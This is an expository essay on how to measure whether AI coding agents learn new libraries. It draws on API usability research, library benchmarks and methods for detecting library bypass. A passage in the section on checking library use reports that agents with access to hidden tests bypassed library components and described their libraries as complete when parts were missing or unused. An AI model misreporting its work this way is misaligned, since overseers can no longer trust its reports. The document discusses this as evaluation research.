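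The apparent benefit came from extra computation. An attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about six times as much as one by a simpler method without a library, or 14 times with the o3-mini model. With GPT-4o mini, the simpler method proved 35.9% of the theorems in 100 attempts, while LEGO-Prover proved 17.5% for the same money. With the two stronger models, the methods were roughly equal. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found a similar problem with TroVE, which had a reported score of 20%, against 12% for a version without a library. When given as many attempts as TroVE, the version without a library scored 24%. TroVE scored 25% after the researchers fixed an error in how it chose its answers, which was not significantly higher.

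These audits don't show that models can't build reusable abstractions, because a system can't reuse a function that no later problem needs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues concede that the maths problems may have been too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the problems had in common.

Later systems have had more success. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an agent extract recurring procedures from its successful runs, such as checking a suspect's alibi in a murder mystery. The procedures are written in English, and a separate call to the model carries each one out. Average accuracy on new problems of the same five kinds rose from 38.8% to 67.4% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 68.2% to 77.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

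They also ran the control that the earlier systems lacked, replacing Gemini's procedures with a generic instruction but keeping the separate calls. Accuracy fell to 67.7%, slightly below that of the original agent, so the gain depended on the content of the procedures and not only on the extra calls. But the new problems closely resembled the old ones, so this is weaker evidence of abstraction than success on a different kind of task would be.

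Frequent reuse doesn't prove much without such a control. *LAGO* (2026) reports that between 79% and 86% of the routines agents ran came from their library, but notes that this measures how often agents retrieve a routine, not whether it helps. A few tools can also account for most of the reuse. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), the most popular tenth of GPT-6 Sol's reused tools received 83% of the later calls. A growing library can also reduce success on individual tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot system, ASPIRE, whose overall success rate rose from 4.7% to 30.5% with a full library, while its success on one task fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew.

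### Comparing agents with people

People also understand abstractions only partially. A programmer may handle dates correctly for years and still get time zones wrong, and most people would make mistakes in a chain of ten operations. If an evaluator required perfect results on all four kinds of item, few programmers would count as having learned the library either.

The ConceptARC results support this objection. People solved 73% of the puzzles on the first attempt, slightly fewer than o3. But when people answered correctly, they used unintended or wrong rules far less often than the models did. The comparison is imperfect, because people saw pictures while the models received numbers, and about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Still, it suggests that people and models with similar scores can differ in what they have understood.

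Most of the harder tests don't compare models with people. The PotARCin team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the standard format, but they didn't formally study how people do in all five formats. Fang and colleagues tested only models. These studies therefore can't show whether a fall from 94% to 35% is worse than a good programmer's would be.

For the price-list library, the evaluator could give programmers who have never seen it the same manual, tools and time limit as the agent, and give the same test items to people who have used it for several weeks. Suppose the newcomers score 95% on single operations and 60% on chains of three, while an agent scores 95% and 58%. The agent's drop would not be evidence that it had learned less than the newcomers. If the agent instead scored 25% on the chains, the evaluator would need to explain the difference.

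A human baseline matters less when deciding whether to rely on the agent's code. If the code makes a shop charge customers the wrong price, it doesn't matter that a human programmer might have made the same mistake.

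## How API usability studies measure learning in programmers

API usability researchers were testing how newcomers learn a library long before AI agents existed. In a typical experiment, they recruit programmers who have never used a particular API, give them tasks that require it, and record how long each task takes, what errors the programmers make and which documentation they read. The programmers often think aloud as they work.

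Testing one API helps its designers, but the results may not apply to other APIs. In *Comparing API Design Choices with Usability Studies*, Stylos, Clarke and Myers (2006) therefore proposed studying a single design choice that many APIs share. The researchers give programmers two versions of an API that differ only in that choice. Both versions can do the same job, so a difference in functionality can't explain why one takes longer to learn.

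### Creating and combining objects

The best-known experiments used languages such as Java, in which programmers build programs from objects. An object holds data and the functions that work on it, which are called methods. A class is the template for one kind of object. In a Java version of the price-list library, each shop's list might be an object of the class `PriceList`, with `merge` as one of its methods.

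Programmers usually create an object by calling its constructor, as in `new PriceList()`. A constructor can require information, such as the shop's name, or let the programmer fill it in later. Stylos and Clarke tested both designs on professional programmers in 2007. The programmers strongly preferred constructors that required nothing and were more effective with them, according to the abstract in Wilson's *Usability Implications of Requiring Parameters in Objects' Constructors* (2011). API designers had expected required information to help because it prevents half-finished objects, but it forced the programmers to commit to details too early and interfered with the way they liked to learn.

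That result may depend on the language. In Java at the time, a constructor call listed values without naming them, as in `new PriceList("Hill Street", 5, true)`. Python lets the programmer name each value, which could make required information much less of a burden.

Ellis, Stylos and Myers (2007) compared two ways to create an object, calling its constructor and using a factory. A factory is a separate function or object that creates it, as in `PriceListFactory.create()`. According to notes on a lecture about the study, in C2 Wiki's *Factory Pattern Considered Harmful*, expert Java programmers took about 20 minutes with a factory and 9.5 with a constructor in one comparison. In another, they took about 7 minutes with a factory and 80 seconds with a constructor. Much of the difficulty was in realising that a factory existed. Stylos, Faulring and colleagues (2009) report in *Improving API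 Documentation Using API Usage Information* that programmers expected a constructor, and that some never got further than discovering that there wasn't one.

*The implications of method placement on API learnability* (Stylos and Myers, 2008) examines how the placement of methods affects programmers learning an API. To send an email, for example, a programmer might write `message.send()` or `mailServer.send(message)`. Programmers often start from one "main" object, here the message, and the study found that they were slower to find other objects when the main object's methods didn't mention them. They were 2.4 to 11.2 times faster when the method was on the class where they expected it. This was a small lab study, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but even a 2.4-fold speedup is large for moving one method.

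None of these changes affected what the APIs could do, but similar differences could distort a comparison between matched libraries. If programs call the familiar library's functions directly but need a factory to reach `merge` in the invented one, the factory, and not the invented library's rules, might cause a lower score.

A design that is hard to learn can still be fine for people who know it. *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables* reports how 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies maintained existing code. One kind of factory pattern was mostly equivalent to a simpler design. The Decorator pattern was better than a simpler design as long as the developer already knew something about the pattern.

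How hard an API is to use also depends on the programmer's working style. Microsoft's *Factory design pattern and usability* explains that factories cause the most trouble for "opportunistic" programmers, who create an object and then look at the editor's list of what it can do. "Systematic" programmers are more likely to find out about the factory before they start writing code.

### Documentation and declared types

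A larger task gives researchers more to measure. In *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (2014), Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues had 25 students write a program that arranges a kitchen delivery using the nearest suitable store and carrier. The API had about 2,000 lines of code and no comments.

The students worked in Dart, a language similar to Java in which declaring types is optional. A declared type specifies what kind of data a function accepts, so a reader of `merge(PriceList a, PriceList b)` can see that it takes two price lists. About half the students got code with declared types (static typing), and the rest got the same code without them (dynamic typing). About half of each group also received six short text files with explanations and examples. The researchers made sure no example exactly matched the task, and they included material the students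 didn't need.

| What the students had | Students | Average total time | Time in the documentation | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types and documentation | 7 | 64 min | 10 min | 54 min |
| Types only | 6 | 118 min | none | 118 min |
| Documentation only | 6 | 137 min | 25 min | 111 min |
| Neither | 6 | 146 min | none | 146 min |

(Times may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Students with declared types finished 15 to 89 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval). The effect of documentation on total time just missed statistical significance (p = 0.075), and became clear only when the researchers subtracted the time spent reading the documentation, which left a difference of 14 to 90 minutes. Three students, all without documentation, ran out of time. The researchers recorded them as finishing at the time limit, so the table probably understates how much the documentation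 helped.

Endrikat and colleagues also conclude that types and documentation reinforce each other. On average, documentation saved students 53 minutes with types and 10 minutes without them. But their test for this combined effect was not significant (p = 0.211), and with six or seven students per group, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The logs show that students opened the documentation less in the second half of the session, and the drop was much larger for those with declared types. The researchers suggest that this group may have learned the API more quickly. The same measure would be misleading for an agent, because a manual it has opened once can stay in its input for the rest of the session. To find out whether an agent still needs the manual, the evaluator has to remove it before a later task.

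### The questions programmers get stuck on

Task times show that a design is hard to learn but not why. To find the reasons, Duala-Ekoko and Robillard (2012), in *Asking and Answering Questions about Unfamiliar APIs*, watched 20 McGill University students work with two real Java APIs that were new to all of them. The students had up to 35 minutes to draw a pie chart and save it as an image, and up to 35 minutes to check whether an XML file followed a given set of rules.

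The researchers recorded the screens and had the students think aloud, which produced about 20 hours of video. They identified every question the students asked about the APIs and grouped them into 20 types. They then coded what each student did to find the answer as a sequence of actions, using eight kinds of action: browse, select, read, navigate, search, switch, use and backtrack.

This gave them a definition of difficulty that did not rely on time. A student had difficulty with a question if they tried to use part of the API in a way it didn't support, or followed an irrelevant path and had to turn back. A type of question counted as hard if at least five students had difficulty with it, they made up at least half of those who asked it, and difficulty arose about half the times it came up. Five types met all three conditions:

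| Question | Times asked | Times with difficulty | Students with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which keywords describe what I need? | 38 | 17 | 7 of 13 |
| How are these two types related? | 8 | 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Is there a helper for working with this object? | 19 | 17 | 12 of 13 |
| How do I create an object without a public constructor? | 57 | 35 | 17 of 19 |
| How do I find out the result of this call? | 15 | 11 | 11 of 13 |

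Three of these five arose because the students needed a class they couldn't reach from the one they were using. In the chart task, the code for saving a chart is in the class `ChartUtilities`, which the chart's own class doesn't reference. Twelve students had trouble finding it, and three failed the task because they never found it.

The last question shows how an expectation can stop people from learning what they have just read. The method that checks an XML file returns nothing. If the file is invalid, it throws an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, so a file that causes no exception is valid. Most students expected the method to return true or false. When they saw that it didn't, they assumed it was the wrong method and looked for another. The 11 students who had difficulty took 6.7 minutes on average to understand the rule. Three never did, including one who spent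 21 minutes on it.

Web searches also led to a relevant example much more often when they contained the name of something in the API. Of 25 such searches, 21 did, compared with 1 of the 13 others. The names may not explain the whole difference, because students who already knew part of the API may also have been better at searching.

Half of the students could use both the web and the official documentation, but they completed no more tasks than the others. One of them found a suitable example after 16 minutes but couldn't adapt it in the remaining 19. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

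### Cognitive dimensions and reported obstacles

Researchers also need a way to describe why a design causes trouble. *Measuring API Usability* (Clarke, 2004), an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes how Clarke's group at Microsoft used a framework called cognitive dimensions, which has 12 scales. The researchers place both the API and a typical user's preferences on each scale, then look for large gaps between the two.

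Five of the scales are especially relevant to a library test. The examples imagine bad versions of the price-list library.

| Dimension | What it describes | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction level | The size of the concepts the API offers | It handles single prices, but the user wants to work with whole lists |
| Work-step unit | How much code one step takes | A program has to open a shop and load its catalogue before it can merge anything |
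| Progressive evaluation | Whether users can check unfinished work | A merged list can't be printed until the program has applied a discount |
| Penetrability | How much users must understand about the code inside, and whether they can | Predicting a merge requires knowing how the library stores sold-out items |
| Role expressiveness | Whether the purpose of code is clear from reading it | Nothing in `merge(a, b, true)` explains what `true` does |

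The remaining seven in Clarke's list are learning style, working framework, premature commitment, API elaboration, API viscosity, consistency and domain correspondence.

In one of Clarke's studies, developers spent a long time searching the help pages for examples. Analysis using the framework indicated that they were looking for a kind of abstraction that the API didn't have, which no help page could have described. The team redesigned the API around what developers expected, and it did much better in the next test. An evaluator who sees an agent search a manual repeatedly should consider whether it is looking for something the library doesn't have before blaming the manual or the agent.

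Surveys ask developers directly what makes APIs hard to learn. In a 2009 survey by Robillard, whose results Kim (2018) reproduces, 36 responses concerned the structure of the API, 17 the developer's own background and experience, and 13 working conditions such as interruptions. Robillard and DeLine later studied 440 professional developers who were learning Microsoft's APIs and found that some of the worst obstacles were in the documentation. Their abstract, in It Will Never Work in Theory's *A Field Study of API Learning Obstacles* (2011), lists five things that matter:

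- an explanation of the design's intent
- code examples
- help with matching parts of the API to a task
- penetrability
- format and presentation

Opinions and reviews of an API can't replace observing developers as they use it. Grill, Polacek and Tscheligi had experts review an API and also observed developers learning it, and the two methods found mostly different problems. A language model's review of a manual is also likely to miss problems that observation would reveal.

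### Asking for the expected interface first

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University use what is probably the most useful method for library tests. Before programmers see the library, the researchers describe a task and ask them to write, on blank paper, the API they would like to use for it. Different people's designs are surprisingly similar.

These sketches also help predict where people will struggle. According to the C2 Wiki notes, nobody in the factory study designed a factory on blank paper. Stylos and colleagues report that in the constructor study, almost everyone's draft code created objects with a constructor, usually one that required no arguments. Programmers then had trouble with the designs they had not expected.

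The interface an agent expects is a direct measure of its habits. In a fresh session, the evaluator describes the job without naming the library or its functions, then asks the agent to write the calls it would expect and predict their results. The description must leave out the rule under test. For the price lists, the evaluator could say that a shopkeeper wants to combine two lists, and ask what the combined price of tea will be if it is 4 in one list and 3 in the other.

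Suppose the evaluator collects many such sketches and compares them with the real library on $m$ design choices. If $q_j$ is the share of sketches that match the library on choice $j$, then a simple measure of how far the library departs from habit is

$$\text{departure} = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}q_j.$$

Here are invented results from 20 sketches:

| Design choice in the real library | Sketches that match |
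|---|---|
| One function takes both lists | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| The function returns a new list | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| The lower price wins | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The average match is 50%, so the departure is 0.5. The separate rows are more informative. This agent would probably write a correct call without much help but assume the wrong rule, so a test of the call would show little learning, while a test of the rule could show a lot. If nearly all the sketches match a library on every row, passing its tests is weak evidence of learning, even if the library is new.

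The measure depends on which choices the evaluator counts, and twenty sketches by one model reflect only that model's habits. It is not yet clear whether departure predicts agents' failures as well as it seems to predict people's. Evaluators can check this by comparing the sketches with the mistakes agents later make.

Sketches can improve a manual too. Stylos and colleagues built Jadeite, a documentation system with "placeholders" for methods that programmers expect but the API lacks. A placeholder for `send` on the message class, for example, directs readers to the class that sends messages. Their first five participants found the email API's message class in 4 minutes on average, compared with 12 for participants in earlier studies who used ordinary documentation. But that gain came mainly from showing popular classes in larger type. Only two people tried the tasks with placeholders, so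 there is little evidence of their effect. In a library test, an evaluator could add a placeholder for `update` that points to `revise`. If the agent's mistakes then disappear, a wrong expectation probably caused them.

### Adapting the experiments for agents

Screening for prior exposure is even more important with agents, but it requires closed-book runs instead of a questionnaire. A student can usually remember whether they have used a charting API, but a model can't reliably report what was in its training data. The two APIs in Duala-Ekoko and Robillard's study would probably fail this screening because both have been public for many years.

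Recording actions also works well for agents, because a harness can log every file an agent opens, every search and every failed call. An evaluator can then find where in a run the agent went wrong. But difficulty needs a different definition, because a failed call was a sign of trouble for the students, while an agent may make one on purpose to find out what a function accepts. An agent is more clearly having difficulty when it repeats the same failed call, or makes a new one that contradicts a result it has already seen.

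Clock time is mostly unsuitable for measuring agents, because an agent's speed depends on its hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are, and it can read in seconds what takes a person an hour. Endrikat and colleagues chose an API too long for the students to read in full, but 2,000 lines would fit easily into a current model's input. Tokens, trial runs and failed calls are better measures of an agent's effort. They should stay separate, since they may give different results. Lewis (2017) describes research on programming languages in which different measures of programmers' effort were uncorrelated.

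Students who have completed a task can't repeat it as newcomers, so Endrikat and colleagues needed a different group for each condition, and a few unusually good programmers in one group could have distorted the result. An evaluator can test the same agent under all four conditions in separate sessions, with nothing carried over. Agents don't get tired as people do, but earlier material builds up in their input during a long session, so the order of tasks within a session can still affect the results.

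Small samples limit research on people. Zhang, Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Data-Driven API Design with Community Usage Data*, note that comparing designs through such studies is costly and that participants are hard to recruit. Agent runs are much easier to repeat, but 100 runs of one agent are more like one person taking a test 100 times than like 100 people taking it once. They give a precise score for that agent on that library, but generalizing to other agents or other unfamiliar libraries requires testing several of each.

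Spoken reasoning is the hardest part of these studies to apply to AI agents. Even with people, Duala-Ekoko and Robillard checked it against what the students did on screen. An agent's written reasoning looks similar, but it is text the model generates, and it may leave out what led to the answer. In the PotARCin tests, models often gave answers that contradicted rules they had written. So if an agent writes that it has read the merge rule and will keep the lower price, an evaluator should check that claim against the log and the program. The evaluator can also change the rule in the manual and run the task again. If the agent describes the new rule but its program still follows the old one, its explanation was not a reliable account of how it chose the code.

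## Whether agents use a library or write around it

An agent that knows a library's rules may still write its own code instead of calling the library. Tests of the output rarely show which it did. In the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, agents passed almost the same share of tests with and without a library.

LibraryDesignBench, a September 2026 benchmark, measures the simplicity of agents' programs as well as their pass rates. In its experiment, agents with an established, human-written library wrote much simpler programs, although pass rates alone would make the libraries seem useless.

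### Scoring a library by the programs built on it

Orlanski and colleagues built LibraryDesignBench to measure how well agents design libraries for other agents. It has 15 design tasks and 242 programming problems in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Haskell. In each task, one agent gets four hours to write a library from a list of required capabilities and two or three sample problems. The list doesn't specify the library's functions. Three less capable agents then write programs with the finished library, with a limit of an hour and $2.50 per problem.

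One task is to write a library that interprets the commands people type into a terminal. One problem in this task requires a program to accept four spellings of the same option, including `-n docs` and `--site-name=docs`. A good library handles all four, so the agent doesn't have to write code for each.

Experts wrote a reference solution to every problem with the established library. The score for an agent's program is

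$$\text{score} = q^2 \times \rho,$$

where $q$ is the share of tests it passes and $\rho$ is its simplicity compared with the reference. The researchers calculate simplicity from four measures: the number of lines, two counts of branches and loops (one of which gives extra weight to nested ones), and a measure based on the number of operators, names and values. If $m$ is one of these measures,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\min\left\{\frac{m(\text{reference})}{m(\text{program})},\ 1\right\}.$$

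A program twice as large as the reference on every measure has a simplicity of 0.5. A program smaller than the reference gets no extra credit.

A program that is as simple as the reference but passes only 80% of the tests scores $0.8^2 \times 1 = 0.64$. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times as large on every measure scores $1^2 \times 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. Without the square, the faulty program would score higher, 0.80 to 0.67.

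The table gives averages over all the problems, with simplicity and score multiplied by 100.

| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | 9.8 cents |
| Human-written | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | 24.0 cents |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | 17.4 cents |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 | 15.5 cents |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 | 17.5 cents |

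The human-written libraries raised the score by about 12 points, entirely because the agents wrote simpler programs. Opus 5.5's libraries raised it slightly more, while DeepSeek's led to a lower score than having no library. Even with the human-written libraries, the agents wrote far more code than the experts, though this is a demanding comparison because the experts had optimised their solutions to make full use of each library.

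### How agents use well-known libraries

A companion benchmark, LibraryUseBench, gives eight models the human-written libraries and a prompt that asks them only to use the library and write little code. Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 66.9.

Under the minimal prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of trials, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version. Every library that Luna skipped was well known, such as Pandas or the web-page reader Beautiful Soup. Luna was using these libraries from memory, and 92% of the programs from those trials still imported them.

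A more detailed prompt instructed Luna to find a library function for each requirement and then justify every line it had written by hand. This raised Luna's simplicity from 48.7 to 60.4, while the share of tests passed barely changed (85.9% and 84.5%). Luna's simplicity with no library was 44.3, so the library made little difference until Luna was given the more detailed prompt.

Higher reasoning effort mainly improved correctness. It raised Luna's pass rate from 51.4% at the lowest setting to 84.5% at the highest, and Luna read about 15 library files per problem instead of 2. In one problem with a text-search library, Luna at low effort searched for a feature that reduces words to their stems. It looked at only the first 100 lines of results, concluded that the feature didn't exist, and scored 0. All six attempts at higher effort used the built-in version and scored between 79 and 96. But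 more reasoning would help with almost any programming task, so better use of the library can't account for the whole increase in pass rate.

LibraryUseBench is a good test of how fully agents use libraries they largely know, but a poor test of learning. Opus 5.5 had the best score while reading only 1.4 library files per problem on average.

### Recalled designs and good designs

On 11 of the 15 design tasks, the agents reproduced the main abstractions of the human-written library. They may have remembered the library or arrived at a similar design because it suits the task.

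The tasks themselves encourage similar designs. The researchers chose an existing library for each task and derived the problems from real programs that used it. A specification that requires commands, flags and options will probably produce a library with objects for commands, flags and options. Human programmers also tend to sketch similar interfaces for the same task, as the API usability studies found.

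But some of the similarities are hard to explain without memory. For the terminal task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both followed clap, the standard Rust library for the job. Clap lets programmers describe a program's options through a chain of calls or through a shorter notation that generates the code. Both models copied the chain of calls, although the shorter notation would have made programs simpler. The shorter notation is also harder to build, which may be why they avoided it. Astra's examples even count repeated options with `ArgAction::Count`, the same name clap uses.

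A different prompt also led to different designs. The researchers told Astra that only coding agents would use its libraries and that the agents' scores would depend on how little code they wrote. They also had Astra write sample programs first and test each library with other agents. Astra then exactly reproduced 13.4% of the human libraries' public names, down from 19.4%, and its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. So the standard design was not the best one for this purpose.

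The agent probably recalled many of the names, but much of the structure follows from the tasks. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could leave an arbitrary quirk of the human-written library out of the specification and see whether the quirk appears in the agent's version.

The similarity matters for tests of learning because an agent-written library can be new but still familiar. An agent that knows clap can guess much of how a similar library works, so it may succeed by analogy rather than by learning the library.

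### Five programs that pass the same test

An evaluator can check whether a program uses a library by looking at what the program loads, what it calls, or what happens when the library changes, but each method can give a wrong result.

Listing a library among a program's requirements is weak evidence that the program uses it. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) compared the packages that agents declared, those present after installation, and those that loaded when the program ran. It detected the loaded packages with strace, a tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system. Some declared packages, which the paper calls "phantom" dependencies, never loaded. Installation is no better evidence, since installing Pandas alone also installs five other packages.

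Loading is slightly stronger evidence, but importing a library loads it even if the program never calls it. A trace also covers only one run, so it can miss a library that the program loads for other inputs.

A call monitor, like the one in NovelAPIBench, records whether the program calls a particular function. Liu and colleagues compare the program's calls with those in a reference solution, which is stricter but can reject a correct program that calls the function differently.

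An evaluator can also search the code for calls without running it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for RepoReuse, a benchmark in which agents extend real Python projects over five rounds. The paper measures the share of functions from the reference solution that the agent's code also calls. This method counts calls in code that never runs, and it penalises an agent that solves the task well with different functions.

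RepoReuse also logs what agents read. In every setup, agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written in earlier rounds, but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. Luna, by contrast, used libraries that it hadn't opened. A log of opened files is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent used the code.

A stronger check is to change the library after the agent has finished and run the program again. The table compares five programs that merge two price lists correctly. The last two columns show the results after the evaluator changes `merge`, first to stop with an error and then to keep the higher price instead of the lower one.

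| Program | Loads the library | Calls `merge` | Fails if `merge` stops with an error | Output changes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `merge` and prints the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imports the library but uses its own loop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calls `merge`, ignores the result and uses its own loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calls `merge`, with its own loop as a backup for errors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
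| Contains a copy of the code for `merge` | No | No | No | No |

Only the last column classifies all five programs correctly. Only the first and fourth depend on `merge` for their answers. The check works only if the two lists have different prices for the same item, and it can't show whether a program also bypasses some other part of the library.

In the data-table study, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with code that did nothing. This method would also expose the third program, but it could miss the fourth program's use of `merge` if the backup loop also runs when the result is empty. They tested 12 cases in which the page appeared not to use a working part of the library, and disabling that part made no difference in any of them. In three comparison cases where the page did use the library, tests failed as expected.

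The same study suggests that access to tests can encourage bypass. When agents could run the hidden tests during development, 7 of 12 runs bypassed at least one of the library's four main parts, compared with none of the 6 runs without access. This comparison is confounded because the agents without access didn't build a demonstration page, so they had nowhere to put the duplicate code. Some agents with access also described their libraries as complete when the parts they listed were missing or unused, so an agent's own report is weak evidence of use.

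### Code size and tasks that need the library

Code size is easy to measure and works in any language, but it is only indirect evidence of library use. For example, the Python expression `{i: min(p[i] for p in (a, b) if i in p) for i in a | b}` merges two price lists without the library and takes one line, as does the library call `merge(a, b)`. A program can also be short because it uses a different library or leaves out difficult cases. Squaring the share of tests passed penalises missing cases, but only if the tests cover them.

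In LibraryDesignBench, the complexity counts for Rust ignore code inside macros, which generate other code, so an agent could improve its score by moving complicated logic into a macro. Simplicity works best as a measure of library use when the library saves a lot of code and the test also checks directly what the program calls.

The evaluator could instead set tasks that are infeasible without the library. Suppose the price-list library includes a table of 5,000 product names, which lists "semi-skimmed" and "half-fat milk" as the same item. No agent could reproduce that table from memory, so a program that correctly merges price lists with such differing names must have got the information from the library.

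But the agent could have got the answer by opening the table directly and doing the rest with its own code. The evaluator can prevent this by running the library on a separate server, where the agent can call its functions but not read its files. The agent might still request only the matching names from the server and write its own code for the merge. Passing these tasks therefore proves that a program used something in the library, but not that it used the abstraction under test.

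By contrast, Orlanski and colleagues required every problem to be solvable without a library. This allows a fair comparison between programs that use a library and programs that don't, but it also lets agents bypass the library. For a test of learning, it seems best to mix tasks that require the library, which show whether an agent can use it at all, with tasks that don't, which show whether the agent chooses to use it.

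### What models choose without instructions

When a prompt doesn't name a library, models tend to choose popular ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The main prompt told models to use an external library, which could have encouraged unnecessary ones, but preferences were similar with other prompts.

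The libraries that models recommended were also a poor predictor of the ones they used in code. Evaluators who want to know which libraries an agent will use should therefore look at its code instead of asking it.

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) found a similar preference for established libraries when six models answered 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The median external library in the answers was almost eight years old and had 6,962 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like.

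These studies used older models without tools. Agents working on real projects use a much wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to public projects and found that the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. The researchers suggest that the context of a project encourages variety.

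However, the agents may not have made many of those choices themselves. Only 1.3% of the proposals added a library to a project's dependencies, so most of the external libraries the agents imported were probably ones the project already used. An agent can stick to a project's existing libraries and still choose NumPy when it starts with an empty folder.

Recent models also write more of the code themselves. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026) reported on 2,430 open-ended requests to Anthropic's coding agent, such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn parts of a program on and off). Custom code was the most common single answer. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with newer models. Custom code made up 11% of the choices by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21.4% of those by Claude Fable 5. For caching (storing results for reuse), the share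 rose from 0% to 57%.

Amplifying sells research to companies that make programming tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The requests covered paid services as well as libraries and were limited to four small starter projects, where custom code is often enough. Still, the increase is large, and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same share as Fable 5 (20.5%).

Because of these preferences, a task that tests learning has to name the library. If the task only asks for a merged price list, an agent that knows the library may still choose Pandas or write a loop.

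### When writing around a library makes sense

An agent that bypasses a library may be making a sound engineering decision. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists whether to use an external library at all among the decisions engineers make. Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in their experiment plan, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, that every external library brings licence terms, possible security holes and future maintenance. These are hard to justify for a job that takes one line of Python.

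For example, Fable 5 wrote a small cache in one project instead of using Redis, a popular program for storing temporary data. It explained that the project ran as a single process and had no Redis or database, and it designed the cache so that a programmer could replace it with Redis later. Fable named Redis as the replacement in all 16 of the caches it wrote, so it clearly knew about the alternative when it chose to write its own.

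A library can also be a poor fit. Orlanski and colleagues had a model examine 810 programs that were longer than the reference and failed at least one test. The model attributed 64% of the cases of extra code to libraries that were too rigid or needed too much code to use, and 14% to missing features. No human checked these judgments, so the exact shares are uncertain. But on 3 of the 15 tasks, agents with no library scored higher than agents with the human-written one, even though the score rewards short programs. Working without a library also cost less than half as much per problem.

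Bypassing a library is much harder to defend when the library belongs to the project itself. The shop already depends on its price-list library, so calling `merge` adds no new licence or supplier. If an agent writes its own loop and the shop later changes the library's rule for expired prices, the loop will still apply the old rule, and customers could see two prices for the same item.

In RepoReuse, the share of projects in which an agent had rewritten existing logic rose from 13.8% after the first round to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. The measure counts new code that skips an existing function but calls most of the functions inside it, so it would miss a complete rewrite.

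Agents seem to reuse more existing functions when the prompt lists them than when it includes their full source code. In a test by Ma, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-plus reused 30.0% of the relevant functions from earlier rounds when the prompt didn't mention them, 67.8% when the prompt listed their names and behaviour, and 29.2% when it contained their full source code. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code didn't, so the encouragement may explain part of the difference.

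When an agent bypasses the library, an evaluator can repeat the task with an instruction to use it. If the agent then writes a correct program with `merge`, it could have used the library the first time and chose not to. If it fails, it may have written its own loop because it hadn't learned how `merge` works.

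## A design for measuring library learning, with worked numbers

No published benchmark seems to compare agents on familiar and matched unfamiliar libraries, with and without documentation, while also checking that the agents use the libraries. Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, and a small team could combine them using the protocol proposed below. The example scores are invented.

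### Building a matched pair

The team picks a library that models know well and invents a second one with the same structure but different behaviour. The closest precedent is PLSemanticsBench, where Thimmaiah and colleagues kept the structure of a programming language's rules and changed what its symbols meant. But an agent can translate swapped or renamed symbols back into familiar ones, so the invented library needs new behaviour as well.

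Python's Counter, the type for tallying things, and the price-list library show what a match looks like for one operation.

| | Counter (familiar) | Price lists (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `a & b` | `merge(a, b)` |
| Main rule | Keep the smaller count | Keep the lower price |
| Item on only one list | Drop it | Keep it |
| Result for {tea 4, milk 2, sugar 1} and {tea 3, milk 5} | {tea 3, milk 2} | {tea 3, milk 2, sugar 1} |

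This pair has two flaws. Both operations keep the smaller number, so an agent that knows Counter could guess half of how `merge` works. Counter also comes with Python, so the team can't easily remove it from the agent's machine. A separately installed package would be a better choice.

In a full pair, each library might have a dozen functions. The team should match the two libraries on the number of inputs, rules and exceptions, the way programs create objects, and the number of calls in a typical solution. It should also write both manuals itself, in the same format and at about the same length. A popular library's official manual can run to hundreds of pages, and comparing it with a ten-page manual for the invented library would mix the effect of familiarity with the effect of length.

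Each library has 20 tasks. Ten are direct tasks, which resemble the manual's examples, and ten are transfer tasks, which require cases or combinations that the manual doesn't show. The team writes the tasks in pairs, one for each library, and finalizes the list before testing any agent. Dropping tasks because an agent passed them would distort the scores, as novelty filters do.

### Running the four conditions

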